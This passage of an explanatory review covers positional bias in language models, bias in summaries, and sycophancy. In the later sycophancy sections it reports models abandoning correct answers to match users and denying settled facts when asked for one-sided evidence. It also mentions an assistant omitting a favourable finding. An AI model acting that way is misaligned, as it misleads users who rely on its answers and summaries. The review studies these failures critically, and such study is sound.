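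Chowdhury calls the lost-in-the-middle effect structurally inevitable, which is too strong. In the theory, only the last token gains influence from residual connections, and the influence of all the others falls steadily from start to end. The official's input ends with the request, so page 149 of the evaluation would not benefit from that gain. In a trained version of the model, the advantage spread over the final 10 to 15 per cent of tokens, which Chowdhury attributes to learning.

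Huan and Yuan (2026) reach a more cautious result in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* by analysing how influence passes backward from the output to the input. Residual connections can preserve a preference for the end that is already present at the output, but they do not necessarily create one. Neither these connections nor the causal mask forces a U shape for every set of weights. Huan and Yuan give conditions that guarantee a U by limiting how strongly the middle can contribute and how the channels of influence can reinforce or cancel one another.

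### Rotary encoding weakens distant links

Many current models use rotary position encoding, or RoPE, to represent how far apart two tokens are. To set an attention weight, a model compares two lists of numbers: the query, which belongs to the token receiving information, and the key, which belongs to the token supplying it. RoPE rotates each list by an angle proportional to its token's position. A query and key that line up well when their tokens are close line up less well when the tokens are far apart, which lowers the attention weight.

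Wu and colleagues analysed the components that rotate most slowly, which earlier work suggests models rely on most. They found that the weight falls roughly in proportion to

e^(−c d² θ²)

where d is the distance in tokens, θ is the rotation per token and c is a constant. A typical θ is 1/10,000 of a radian. If c is 1, purely for illustration, a distance of 1,000 tokens lowers the weight by 1 per cent and a distance of 10,000 lowers it by 63 per cent. The effect would be slight in a 3,000-token test and could be large in a long report. At this rotation speed, though, the result covers only inputs of up to about 31,000 tokens, roughly half the length of the official's evaluation.

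RoPE cannot be the sole cause of the U shape. When Chowdhury removed it from the untrained Qwen2 model, the influence profile hardly changed, because rotating random lists of numbers leaves them random. RoPE can still matter after training, when queries and keys line up. In the small networks that Wu and colleagues trained, RoPE partly offset the preference for early items. ALiBi, an alternative that lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between tokens, offset it more.

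Distance effects also help explain why a whole stretch near the end can have an advantage, not only the final token. If nearby tokens get more attention, the last token's neighbours share its advantage. For the ALiBi models, Herasimchyk and colleagues predicted a broad U shape using only the causal mask, the distance penalty and the measured residual splits, leaving the content of the text out of their attention calculation.

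Adding layers counteracts this effect. In Wu and colleagues' analysis of ALiBi without residual connections, the most influential token is about t/(e^m − 1) places back, where t is the number of layers and m is the size of the penalty. With their setting of m = 0.8, that token is between one and two places back with two layers and about eight places back with ten.

### The first token absorbs spare attention

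In many trained models, the first token receives a very large share of attention even when it only marks the start of the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Each layer of a model runs many attention operations, called heads, side by side. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) measured the proportion of heads in three Llama 3.1 models that gave the first token an average weight above 0.8. It was 46 per cent in the smallest model, 73 per cent in the middle one and 78 per cent in the largest.

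An attention head's weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. Lee (2025) points out in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* that the first token is a convenient place for it because every later token can attend to the first.

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks also protect the model from over-mixing. In the three-token example, every row of the matrix approaches 1, 0, 0 as the number of layers grows, so all three tokens end up with the same content and become indistinguishable. Lee compares this to stirring paints until only one colour is left. A head that puts its weight on a token that contributes almost nothing has almost no effect, which slows the mixing.

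Several experiments support this explanation. In Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues replaced a single word, for example "greatest" with "best", and tracked how far the change spread through the states of the other tokens. The change spread much more when they removed the start marker. They also trained small models on equal amounts of text cut into pieces of different lengths. Models trained on 128-token pieces had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer pieces, where there is more to mix, had many.

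When a model had always been trained with a start marker, removing the marker raised its prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56. Models trained without a start marker used whichever token came first as the attention sink. The token's position seems to matter more than its meaning, so a sink should not be taken as evidence that the model gives extra weight to the content of the opening paragraph.

### Attention weights do not show what a model used

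A token can get a high attention weight and still contribute little. Attention multiplies each token's weight by a list of numbers called the token's value, and in one Gemma 7B head that Barbero and colleagues examined, the start marker had the smallest value of any token in the example. Suppose the start marker has a weight of 0.8 and a value of size 0.01, while a word on page 70 has a weight of 0.05 and a value of size 1. The marker contributes 0.008 and the word contributes 0.05, about six times as much.

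The weights are even harder to interpret in a model with many layers, because after the first layer each token's state contains information from other tokens. A late layer can put all its weight on the last token and still use a fact from page 2. Researchers can track this mixing by multiplying the matrices of successive layers, as in the three-token example. But this method still treats every weight as a measure of contribution unless they also account for the values, as Herasimchyk and colleagues did for models with RoPE.

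*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* measures more directly how much each position contributes to a prediction in GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B. The method gradually changes the input from blank to the real text and adds up how much each token's state at a given layer affects the score of the predicted next word. The researchers slid a ten-word window along each text so that the same words appeared in every position. The contributions by position were nearly identical across eight natural texts and one with shuffled words, so they reflect the models more than the content.

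The last two of the ten words supplied about 30 to 40 per cent of the contribution in the early layers, compared with the 20 per cent expected if position made no difference. Their share rose with depth, until the last word alone supplied nearly everything in the final layer. The first two words' share peaked in the early layers, at above 25 per cent in Llama-3 and GPT-Neo, then fell and levelled off.

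This study measured something different from Wu and colleagues, so its result need not contradict their finding that depth favours the start. Wu and colleagues traced the final state back to the original tokens. The layer-by-layer method shows where the useful information is at each stage. By the final layer, that information has to be in the last token's state, because the model makes its prediction from there, but some of it may have come from the first word. The layer-by-layer study also used very short windows. When the researchers repeated it with 50 words, the middle scored even lower, which is closer to the pattern in long texts.

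To find out whether a model used a passage, researchers have to change or remove it and see how the output changes. Herasimchyk and colleagues blanked out tokens to check their main results in this way. Attention calibration, a remedy that adjusts the attention weights, needs the same kind of test.

### Training can produce the same curve

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, argue that position bias is an adaptation to the tasks a model is trained on. Some tasks need information from anywhere in the input (a long-term memory demand), while others mostly need recent information (a short-term demand). They propose that long-term demands produce primacy, short-term demands produce recency, and a mixture produces the U-shaped curve.

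The researchers trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a small Llama 3.2 model from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. In "free recall", a task borrowed from psychology, the model had to reproduce the whole list in any order. In "running span", it had to reproduce only the last one to seven items. A third group of models had to do both tasks.

Models trained on free recall reproduced almost every item, but tended to begin with the first and continue in order. Their primacy effect was therefore mainly in where they started, not in how much they remembered. Models trained on running span did best with the most recent items, as their task required. When GPT-2 was trained on both tasks, its accuracy across the full list became U-shaped. After the same training, the larger Llama model still recalled nearly everything, but began from either end of the list.

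The recency result is almost built into the task, since running span requires only the most recent items. The primacy result is more surprising because free recall requires every item equally. To find its source, Salvatore and colleagues trained two other kinds of model on the same task. A recurrent network, which processes items one at a time in order, also showed primacy. T5, whose encoder lets every item draw on every other in both directions, did not. Processing items in order therefore seems to matter, even without the causal mask of an attention layer. But they tested only one model of each kind, so other differences between the models could also have contributed.

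The researchers then disrupted the layers with the strongest attention sinks. Free recall got worse, most of all for the first item, and the GPT-2 models that had trained on both tasks no longer showed U-shaped recall. Running span hardly changed. Disrupting whole layers could damage more than the sinks, but the nearly unchanged running-span scores are evidence against general damage, and disrupting attention at other positions harmed recall only locally.

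Lists of random nouns are very different from ordinary text. In a somewhat closer experiment, the models saw a list of symbols, then part of it again, and had to give the symbols that came next. The U-shaped curve appeared when the training questions mixed evenly spread positions with mostly recent ones, though it was much shallower in the Llama model. Real training data may create a similar short-term demand, since most of the training signal that Zhu and colleagues measured came from tokens with little earlier text from the same document. Nobody has yet shown that this demand explains the dip in a large commercial model.

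### The explanations mostly fit together

Experiments with small networks suggest how architecture and training can each make position matter. When every position was equally likely to matter in training, Wu and colleagues' networks favoured the start and Salvatore and colleagues' models began there. Architecture plausibly produces this tendency, and a mixture of demands in training adds the advantage at the end.

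Wu and colleagues also varied where the answer appeared in their training data. The U emerged when the answer was always either first or last, but not when it was only first, only in the middle, only last or evenly spread. The networks also needed a position encoding to produce the U, because those with only a causal mask learned to prefer the start but not the end. In MIT News' *Unpacking the bias of large language models*, Wu recommends design changes and, for models whose original data were skewed, further training.

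The main disagreement is over how much training can undo the architecture's positional bias. Chowdhury found that the most influential position in Qwen2 had about 100 times the influence of the least influential one before training and about 1,000 times afterwards, and concluded that ordinary training does not overcome the architecture. But relying on the beginning and end may help a model predict ordinary text, in which case training would reduce the middle's influence even if it could increase it. The near-perfect free recall across all 64 positions shows that a model with a causal mask and residual connections can use the middle of a short list when its training requires it.

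Some reported correlations support the architectural theories less strongly than their high values suggest. Chowdhury gives a rank correlation of 0.99 for the untrained Qwen2 model and cites values of 0.88 to 0.98 for Herasimchyk and colleagues' predictions in pretrained models. A rank correlation of 1 means that two profiles have the positions in the same order of influence, regardless of the size of the differences. A model that loses 2 percentage points in the middle could match a theory as well as one that loses 40. The correlations also concern sensitivity to small changes in the input, not correct answers. Chowdhury does not treat the two as equivalent, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link to retrieval accuracy for future work.

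In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy varied less with position in larger models. Larger models usually have more layers, so we would expect the opposite if extra layers strengthened the bias and nothing offset it. The researchers put one relevant document at five different places among 20. In English, the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and 2.3 for the far larger Qwen3-235B. It was 2.7 points for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. With 500 questions per language, gaps of about two points could be partly chance.

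The same models can treat positions less evenly in other conditions. DeepSeek-V4's gap was 6.2 points in Arabic. Since the architecture is the same across languages, this suggests that experience with a language also matters. The prompt can add bias too. On English multiple-choice questions, moving the correct option changed DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy by at most 1.6 points when it answered directly, but by 10.1 points after five worked examples. Li and colleagues note that the correct answers in such examples may not be evenly spread over the options, so a model can pick up a preference for a position from the prompt.

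## Do summaries give more weight to what comes first?

Summaries written by language models tend to resemble the opening of their source slightly more than the rest, but studies disagree about how much of this is due to position. Summaries are harder to test than answers because no single summary is right. A model asked for the average reading score in year 8 either gives the correct figure or doesn't. But a one-page summary of a 150-page evaluation has to leave out more than 99 per cent of the text, and two careful people would keep different things. Liu and colleagues could move a passage and count the correct answers, but someone studying summaries must first decide what a good one would contain.

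### When favouring the opening is correct

Olabisi and Agrawal (2024) point out in *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization* that news articles lead with their main points, so copying the first few sentences of one can score higher than many summarisation models. Researchers call heavy reliance on the opening "lead bias". Studies have found that important material is less concentrated at the start of most other kinds of text.

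In *Revisiting Zero-Shot Abstractive Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models*, Chhabra, Askari and Mohapatra (2024) compared model summaries with human summaries of the same articles. They define position bias as a model drawing on parts of the text that the human summarisers do not favour. To measure it, they matched each summary sentence to the article sentence it most resembled, divided each article into ten segments, and compared which segments the human and model summaries drew on.

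In two news collections, summaries by people, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-2 all relied on the opening, so the models showed little bias compared with people. Both models also stayed close to the human pattern on Reddit posts, where people drew evenly on the whole text. They differed from people on XSum, a collection that requires summaries of one or two sentences for articles of up to 286 sentences. People again drew on the whole text, but the models relied heavily on the beginning. Chhabra and colleagues suggest that such a tight limit leads models to pick a single sentence from the opening. If that still holds, a two-sentence summary of the tutoring evaluation would be more likely to give the opening too much weight than a full-page summary.

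Word overlap with a human summary, the usual measure of quality, did not reliably indicate position bias. Models with higher overlap scores tended to have more position bias on XSum but less on Reddit.

Order can also affect which group a summary represents best. Olabisi and Agrawal collected tweets on 25 topics, with 30 per topic in each of three varieties of English: African-American, Hispanic-aligned and White-aligned. They gave seven models the 90 tweets on each topic, either shuffled or grouped by variety, and asked for a five-sentence summary. When the tweets were grouped, the summaries were on average most similar to whichever group came first. The gap in similarity between the best- and worst-represented groups averaged 0.09 to 0.14, compared with 0.04 for shuffled tweets. Measures of writing quality hardly changed, so the imbalance would not have been obvious to a reader.

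Most of the effect came from older summarisation models. When White-aligned tweets came first, summaries by BART, a model from 2019, scored 0.64 for similarity to that group and 0.41 and 0.45 for the other two. The effect was weaker in GPT-3.5. Claude 3 Opus's summaries were slightly closer to the White-aligned tweets in every order, including the shuffled one. The gap was always 0.05 or 0.06, so position cannot explain it.

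### Closeness to the first third

A later study looked for the same tendency within single documents. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, had models summarise 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. They split each source into thirds and measured how similar the summary was to each third, using a model that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. Their primacy score is the percentage of summaries for which:

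similarity to the first third > similarity to the middle third + 0.05

The average was 10.12 per cent. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to label each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral, and the summary's label differed from its source's in 26.42 per cent of cases.

These figures are higher than those in the first preprint, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), which gave 5.94 and 21.86 per cent. They rose because Alessa and colleagues added two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B, after a reviewer asked why they had left out those families. The table gives the primacy score for each model, and its 12 figures average the published 10.12 per cent.

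| Model | Product reviews | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 23.7% | 17.6% |

The two newest models had the highest primacy scores. Gemma scored highest of all and was also the largest open model in the test. Getting better at finding facts evidently does not guarantee a lower primacy score.

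It is less clear what the score measures. The researchers never moved any text, so they could not separate the effect of the opening's position from the effect of its content. An interview often begins by introducing the guest and the subject, and a good summary would include both. The score also doesn't count summaries that are closer to the middle third by the same margin. Counting them would have given some idea of ordinary variation. The researchers describe the 0.05 threshold as a simple heuristic. In statistical tests on the five open models, the average lean towards the first third was too consistent to be chance. But the leans were small. For GPT-3.5-Turbo on product reviews, the average similarity was 0.848 for the first third, 0.826 for the middle and 0.825 for the end.

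A further reason for caution is that the primacy score must partly reflect something other than neglect of the middle. One of the 18 remedies tried in the first preprint was to summarise each third of the text separately, allowing about the same length for each, and join the three summaries. The result can hardly neglect the middle, yet Llama-3-8B's primacy score on product reviews rose from 7.0 to 15.1 per cent.

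The study also had no human summaries for comparison. Alessa and colleagues argue that every part of their chosen texts matters equally, so a summary should not favour any part. In the published reviews of their paper, the area chair accepted a similar argument about sentiment in product reviews but rejected the claim about interviews, on the grounds that summarising a text would be pointless if all its parts were equally important.

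### Changes of tone and their effect on readers

A summary can change a text's sentiment without favouring its opening. In one example from the first preprint, a reviewer praises a tablet's apps and custom home pages, complains about its storage, and ends by returning it. GPT-3.5-Turbo's summary mentions the praise briefly, then concentrates on the faults and the return. The sentiment label changed from neutral to negative and the summary leaned towards the end of the review, though many readers would still consider it fair.

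Some of the 26.42 per cent may also be labelling error. In a check on 500 reviews, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the customers' star ratings 92 per cent of the time. If its errors on the source and the summary were independent, they alone would produce an apparent change in about 15 per cent of pairs. The true contribution is probably smaller, because the model may mislabel a review and its summary in the same way.

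When a summary changes the tone, it can affect what people decide. Alessa and colleagues tested this with neutral or negative reviews that a model had turned into positive summaries. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews or summaries of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. According to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 83.7 per cent of cases, against 52.3 per cent for the originals. They were also willing to pay 4.5 per cent more.

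The study's abstract reports that people were "32% more likely" to buy, but 32 is roughly the gap in percentage points; the relative increase was about 60 per cent. Both figures apply only to summaries the researchers selected for a large change of tone. In the first preprint, about 4 per cent of review summaries from each of the four models shifted from neutral or negative to positive. The experiment shows that such a shift can greatly affect whether people buy, but it doesn't test the effect of an ordinary summary, or of one that only gives extra weight to a review's opening. Summaries are also shorter and tidier than reviews, which may have contributed to the difference.

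### Three articles in six orders

For *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) collected 120 American news articles about abortion and arranged them in 40 sets of three. Each set had one article that supported abortion rights, one that opposed them and one neutral report, all of similar length. Ma gave Gemini 2.5 Flash each set in all six possible orders and asked for a neutral overview of 150 to 220 words that represented all sides fairly.

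Ma compared each overview with its three source articles using three measures. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them. BERTScore matches each word with the word in the other text that is closest in meaning in context, so a paraphrase can score well. SummaC estimates whether the statements in a summary follow from the source.

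The table shows how much of the variation in each score the article's position explained, as a percentage.

| Article | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | SummaC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports abortion rights | 7.2 | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| Neutral | 7.1 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Opposes abortion rights | 3.8 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

Only the BERTScore effects were statistically significant. An article scored between 0.021 and 0.038 higher when it came first than when it came second or third, and its score did not differ between second and third place.

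Ma argues that the model adopts the first article's vocabulary and line of argument. BERTScore can detect this, but ROUGE-L misses much of it because the model rewords what it reads, and SummaC measures factual support rather than framing. The ROUGE-L result for articles supporting abortion rights narrowly missed significance, which is consistent with ROUGE-L being less sensitive. However, Ma inferred this explanation from the pattern of scores and did not examine which words or arguments the overviews had borrowed. The SummaC result gives no sign that the first article supplied more of the facts, although its scores were low everywhere and might have missed a modest difference.

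This is a practical concern for tools that combine several sources. Ma's example is Google's AI Overviews, which use Gemini models to summarise search results. If the first source shapes how the summary is framed, a search engine's ranking affects the answer's wording as well as which pages it draws on. However, the experiment covered only one model and one topic, and it did not test AI Overviews.

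### Thirteen models and no effect

Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) used a larger collection of news in *When Bigger Isn't Better* and reached a different conclusion. They assembled 742 articles on 181 events, with each event covered by at least one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning publisher. Thirteen open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families summarised each event four times, once with the articles in random order and once with each political leaning first.

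The researchers scored the summaries on five measures of fairness. Three covered overall balance: the share of sentences with a neutral tone, the gap between the most and least represented leanings, and the distance between the political mix of the summary and that of the sources. The other two were how many of the people and organisations in the news the summary mentioned, and whether it kept the sources' attitude towards the main ones. They compared each of the three fixed orders with the random one on all five measures for each of 13 models, making 195 tests. None was significant, and the average difference was 0.061 standard deviations.

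Calculated the same way, Ma's BERTScore differences are roughly 0.4 to 0.65 standard deviations. The two studies either disagree or measured different things.

The choice of models cannot fully explain the different results. Huang and colleagues did not test Gemini, but they did test Gemma-3-27B, which had the highest primacy score in the study by Alessa and colleagues. Its summaries in that study were often closer to the first third of a document, but in Huang and colleagues' study, the fairness of its summaries did not depend on which article came first.

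The measures explain more, because they can miss an effect of order. Suppose that a summary has 60 per cent left-leaning and 20 per cent right-leaning sentences when a left-leaning article comes first, and the reverse when a right-leaning article does. The order has reversed the summary's lean, but the gap between left and right is 40 percentage points both times. The researchers' comparisons of wording have a similar weakness. They compared each summary with all its source articles and reported one score per order, so greater similarity to the first article could offset less similarity to the others.

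Even so, if the first article strongly influenced the summary, the results should show some sign of it, because many of the models already leaned one way. When Gemma-3-27B summarised equal numbers of left, centre and right articles in random order, its output was 66 per cent right-leaning and 25 per cent left-leaning. Putting a left-leaning article first should then have narrowed the gap, and putting a right-leaning one first should have widened it. Across all events, the gap was 0.579 with a left-leaning article first and 0.583 with a right-leaning one first. That result is hard to reconcile with a large effect on the political balance of the summary, though it is compatible with a small effect on wording, like the one Ma found.

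The tasks also differed. Ma asked for 150 to 220 words, while Huang and colleagues asked for a comprehensive summary and mostly got 250 to 400 words. A tighter limit forces a model to leave more out, and Chhabra and colleagues found the strongest lead bias where the limit was tightest. Running Ma's comparison on the 181 events, with the same 13 models and two or three length limits, would show how much each difference matters.

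### Longer texts and missing claims

All these texts were short. Alessa and colleagues capped their sources at 4,000 tokens, and the interviews averaged about 1,200. Huang and colleagues kept each set of articles below 5,000 words, or about 6,700 tokens, a ninth of the length of the official's evaluation. They found that factual consistency was usually somewhat lower for the longest sets than for the shortest, but that is an effect of length, not position. In tests with questions, the advantage of the start faded as the context window filled, so summaries of a 150-page report may not favour the opening as summaries of short texts do.

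Newer models may also behave differently. Li and colleagues found that models that reason at length before answering showed almost no position bias on multiple-choice questions and questions about several documents. Those tasks have right answers that the model can check its reasoning against. The same reasoning may help less with choosing what to include in a summary, where the model has no such check.

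Similarity scores have another limit, which matters more to the official. They measure how closely a summary resembles part of a text, but not which claims it kept. A summary that discusses tutoring, attendance and reading scores will resemble page 70 of the evaluation even if it omits or reverses the favourable result there. A better test would be to list the source's main claims and check whether each one appears in the summary, then reorder the source's sections and check a new summary the same way.

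Xu, Wu and Chang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs*, tested a similar question with videos of up to two minutes. They gave nine models two or four videos at a time, rotated the order so that each video appeared in every position, and asked for a separate summary of each. For cooking, household and leisure videos, GPT-5.1 judged how many sentences of a human summary the model's summary covered. For news, they measured how much of the human summary's wording reappeared in the model's, because the essential details were often names and places.

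The models showed no general preference for the first or the last video. With four news clips, seven of the nine models covered the middle two slightly less well than the outer two, but the difference was never more than 1.5 percentage points. The largest effects came from pairs of short household videos, where GPT-5.4 covered the first video better and Gemini 3.1 Pro the second. On a scale where zero means no preference, they scored −15 and +18. With four videos, both scored about +2. Each setting had only 27 groups of videos, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The models also had to write something about every video, so they could not skip one altogether, as a model summarizing a report can skip a chapter.

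Measuring coverage also shows why a low bias score is not enough. Xu and colleagues note that a model can appear even-handed by describing every video in the same vague terms, while an imbalance can be easier to see in a stronger model's output because it keeps more detail. An assistant that reduced each chapter of the evaluation to "results were mixed" would show no position bias, but the official would still not learn what is on page 70.

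## How readily does a model adopt a view stated in the question, and why?

How readily a model adopts a user's view depends on how reliably it can answer the question on its own and on how the user words the view. In tests from 2026, models never agreed with users who denied that DNA carries genetic information. But open models dropped about a fifth of their correct answers to quiz and science questions when the user suggested a wrong one.

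Much of this research follows *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five chat assistants on four free-text tasks. In one, the user asked for comments on a piece of writing and mentioned liking or disliking it. In another, the user asked a factual question and added a guess. The other two tested whether the assistants backed down when challenged and whether they repeated a user's mistake. All five tended to side with the user. The researchers also examined data used to train assistants, in which people chose the better of two replies. People were more likely to choose a reply that matched the user's views, and they sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a correct one.

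A user can state a view along with the question or wait until the model has answered. Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *SycEval*, using mathematics and medical questions. The models adopted the user's contrary view in 61.8 per cent of cases when the user stated it in advance, and in 56.5 per cent when it came as a rebuttal. In mathematics, stating the view in advance also led to more wrong answers (8.1 per cent of cases, against 3.5 per cent for rebuttals). Overall, the models moved to a correct answer in 43.5 per cent of cases and to a wrong one in 14.7 per cent, so most of the changes counted as sycophancy improved the answer.

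### Mentioning an opinion and asking for support

Adas and colleagues tested opposite opinions on ten topics with 160 prompts. Each prompt introduces the user's opinion with "I believe" or "I think" and ends with a yes-or-no question. Half the prompts tell the model to focus on evidence either for or against the user's view. The rest give no instruction and put the question either in the user's terms ("Is abortion totally justified?") or in the opposite terms ("Is abortion totally unjustified?"). Using both wordings lets the researchers distinguish agreement with the user from a tendency to answer yes.

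The baseline match rate is one half. A match rate of r means that reversing the user's view shifts the model's answers by 2r − 1, so a rate of 0.55 means a shift of 10 percentage points. When the prompt includes an instruction to answer in a particular direction, the match rate measures how often the model does so.

| Topic | Opinion only mentioned | Told to support or challenge it |
|---|---|---|
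| Second World War | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| LGBT rights | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Freedom of speech | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Climate change | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Greatest philosopher | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Abortion | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| French Revolution | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| DNA | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Angles of a triangle | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Gravity | 0.48 | 0.68 |

When users only mentioned an opinion, the match rate was significantly above one half for the first four topics in the table. The largest shift was about 13 points. The three factual topics, at the bottom of the table, showed no significant effect. The abstract's claim that models follow the prompt "even in factual contexts" holds only when users gave an instruction.

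Instructions had a much larger effect, even on facts. Some users correctly said that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees and then asked for evidence against their view. The models' match rates imply that at least 78 per cent of the replies denied this fact. One reply justified the denial by switching to triangles on curved surfaces. The request for one-sided evidence does not excuse these denials, because the prompt also asked a question of fact.

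The models differed more in how often they followed instructions than in how they responded to a view the user only mentioned. Gemini 3 Pro followed instructions most often (0.84), but its match rate was 0.50 when the user only mentioned a view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions least often (0.59). Only Qwen 2.5 72B (0.57) and GPT-5 Nano (0.54) leaned significantly towards a view the user only mentioned. The paper's discussion lists Claude instead of Qwen, but its table gives Claude a rate of 0.52, which could be chance. Having the models reason for longer made almost no difference.

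### What a yes or no can hide

The baseline of one half is right only if every reply takes a side and users on each side receive the same number of replies. On abortion, about 10 per cent of replies took neither side, which lowers the match rate without making the model more independent. Among the replies that took a side, the rate was 0.56, about the same as for the topics with significant effects. On DNA, the results include 240 replies to users who stated the fact but only 180 to users who denied it. A model that always answered correctly would have had a match rate of 0.57, so the reported 0.52 is not evidence of sycophancy.

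Negated questions cause another problem because two models that agree about gravity can answer "Does gravity not cause objects to fall toward Earth?" differently, one with "Yes, it does" and the other with "No, that is wrong." According to the scoring, the models contradicted 20 per cent of the users who correctly said that gravity makes things fall. Neither sycophancy nor independent judgment would explain this, so the more likely explanations are misread negatives and quibbles about whether gravity is a force.

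The significance tests also overstate the evidence, because they count ten replies to the same prompt as ten independent results. They also test only for rates above one half. The models' match rate on the French Revolution was further from one half than on any other topic, but the paper reports it as not significant because it was below one half, meaning the models usually contradicted the user. The effect of instructions is large enough to hold up despite these problems, but the small effects of a bare opinion might not be.

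A model that answers "no" may also be refusing to choose. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), Parikh asked 106 models for one-word answers about everyday decisions. A coder read 47 longer replies that opened with "no", without knowing which prompt each came from, and judged that 24 were refusals or meant "it depends". Parikh therefore counted only how often models said yes.

The official who thinks the tutoring scheme failed would not normally ask for a yes or no, and a page of findings can support a reader's view without explicitly agreeing with it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) allows for this with a scale of seven kinds of response: strong challenge, soft challenge, clarifying questions, neutral, omission, implicit validation and explicit validation. Omission means leaving out a relevant concern, as the assistant did with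 the favourable result on page 70. The scale places omission closer to agreement than a neutral reply is.

The researchers also list subtler forms of agreement, such as matching the user's certainty or deferring without reason. Whether any of these is a fault depends on the claim, so they first use a language model to label each claim as, for example, valid, unsupported, contested or a matter of personal values. They then count agreement as inappropriate only if the claim called for correction or qualification. The model's labels matched the majority of three human judges on 92 per cent of 299 test items.

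### Why the comparison needs a neutral message

Replacing the user's opinion with a neutral message on the same topic, in the same place, is a better control than deleting it. For example, "I think the tutoring scheme failed" might become "I have been asked to read about the tutoring scheme". Deleting the opinion removes the whole message, which shortens the input and turns a conversation into an isolated question. Either change could affect the answer, so the comparison would not be fair.

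In *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026) gave eight models decision problems in two versions, one worded plainly and one worded to trigger a known human bias, such as loss aversion. They presented each problem with no earlier message, after a neutral message, and after a message in which the user showed one of nine biases. The bias score measures how far a model's decision differs between the two versions, with 0 meaning no difference. The table gives average scores for four of the models.

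| Model | No message | Neutral message | Biased message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.350 | 0.436 | 0.401 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | 0.397 | 0.378 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.467 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.330 |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the total effect splits into two parts:

0.401 − 0.350 = (0.436 − 0.350) + (0.401 − 0.436)

0.051 = 0.086 − 0.035

Receiving any message raised this model's bias score by 0.086, while the biased content lowered it by 0.035. Without the neutral message for comparison, a study would have attributed the net increase to the user's bias. Six of the eight models were more biased after a biased message than after none, but in six of the eight the biased content lowered the score compared with a neutral message, significantly so in five. The researchers suggest that an openly biased message may trigger resistance that the models learned in training.

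These scores measure flawed decisions, not agreement with the user, so they do not show that models resist stated opinions. Users with a particular bias, such as loss aversion, were no more likely to increase that bias in the model than users with a different one. The models are old by the standards of late 2026. The paper's main text and appendix also describe the scoring differently, which makes the effect sizes less certain, but the lesson about controls does not depend on those sizes.

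### The wording that moves models most

A question can favour an answer by naming it, even without expressing an opinion. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models short cases from law, finance and medicine. In one, a customer wants to sue a shop that has closed and asks whom to name in the claim. The correct category is "courts". The researchers asked a neutral multiple-choice question, then versions that named either the correct category or a wrong one, such as "consumer". Accuracy was 55 to 62 per cent on the neutral question, 70 to 90 per cent when the question named the correct category, and 48 to 62 per cent when it named a wrong one.

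Smaller models were much more sensitive to a view stated in the question. Naming the correct option instead of a wrong one changed accuracy by 50 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B but by only 6 for Llama 3.1 70B. In the Gemma 3 family, the difference was 60 points for the smallest model tested and 34 for the largest.

Kim and colleagues also tried adding a misleading premise, such as the customer being dissatisfied with the shop. This seemed to do far less harm than naming the wrong option, but accuracy with only a misleading premise was 67 to 85 per cent, higher than on the neutral question, and a misleading premise should not raise accuracy. In the paper's yes-or-no examples, the questions with only a misleading premise also name the correct option. If the multiple-choice versions did too, their results are not evidence that premises are harmless. A cleaner comparison is among questions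 that already named a wrong option, where adding a misleading premise did not lower accuracy in eight of the nine models.

The official therefore takes a greater risk by asking "Was poor attendance the main problem?" than by asking "What were the main problems?", even though neither question expresses a view. The study covered only open models that answered without reasoning first, so the risk may be smaller with a leading model.

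Parikh tested the short phrases people use to ask for confirmation. Every model had to consider both options in each of 20 decisions, which included naming a cat and choosing between job offers. The question came in three wordings, each with a neutral form, a confident form ending in "right?" and a tentative form ending in "maybe?". The table shows how often, on average, the models said yes.

| Wording | Neutral | "…, right?" | "…, maybe?" |
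|---|---|---|---|
| Is Luna the better choice? | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| Luna or Willow: is Luna the better choice? | 31% | 29% | 59% |
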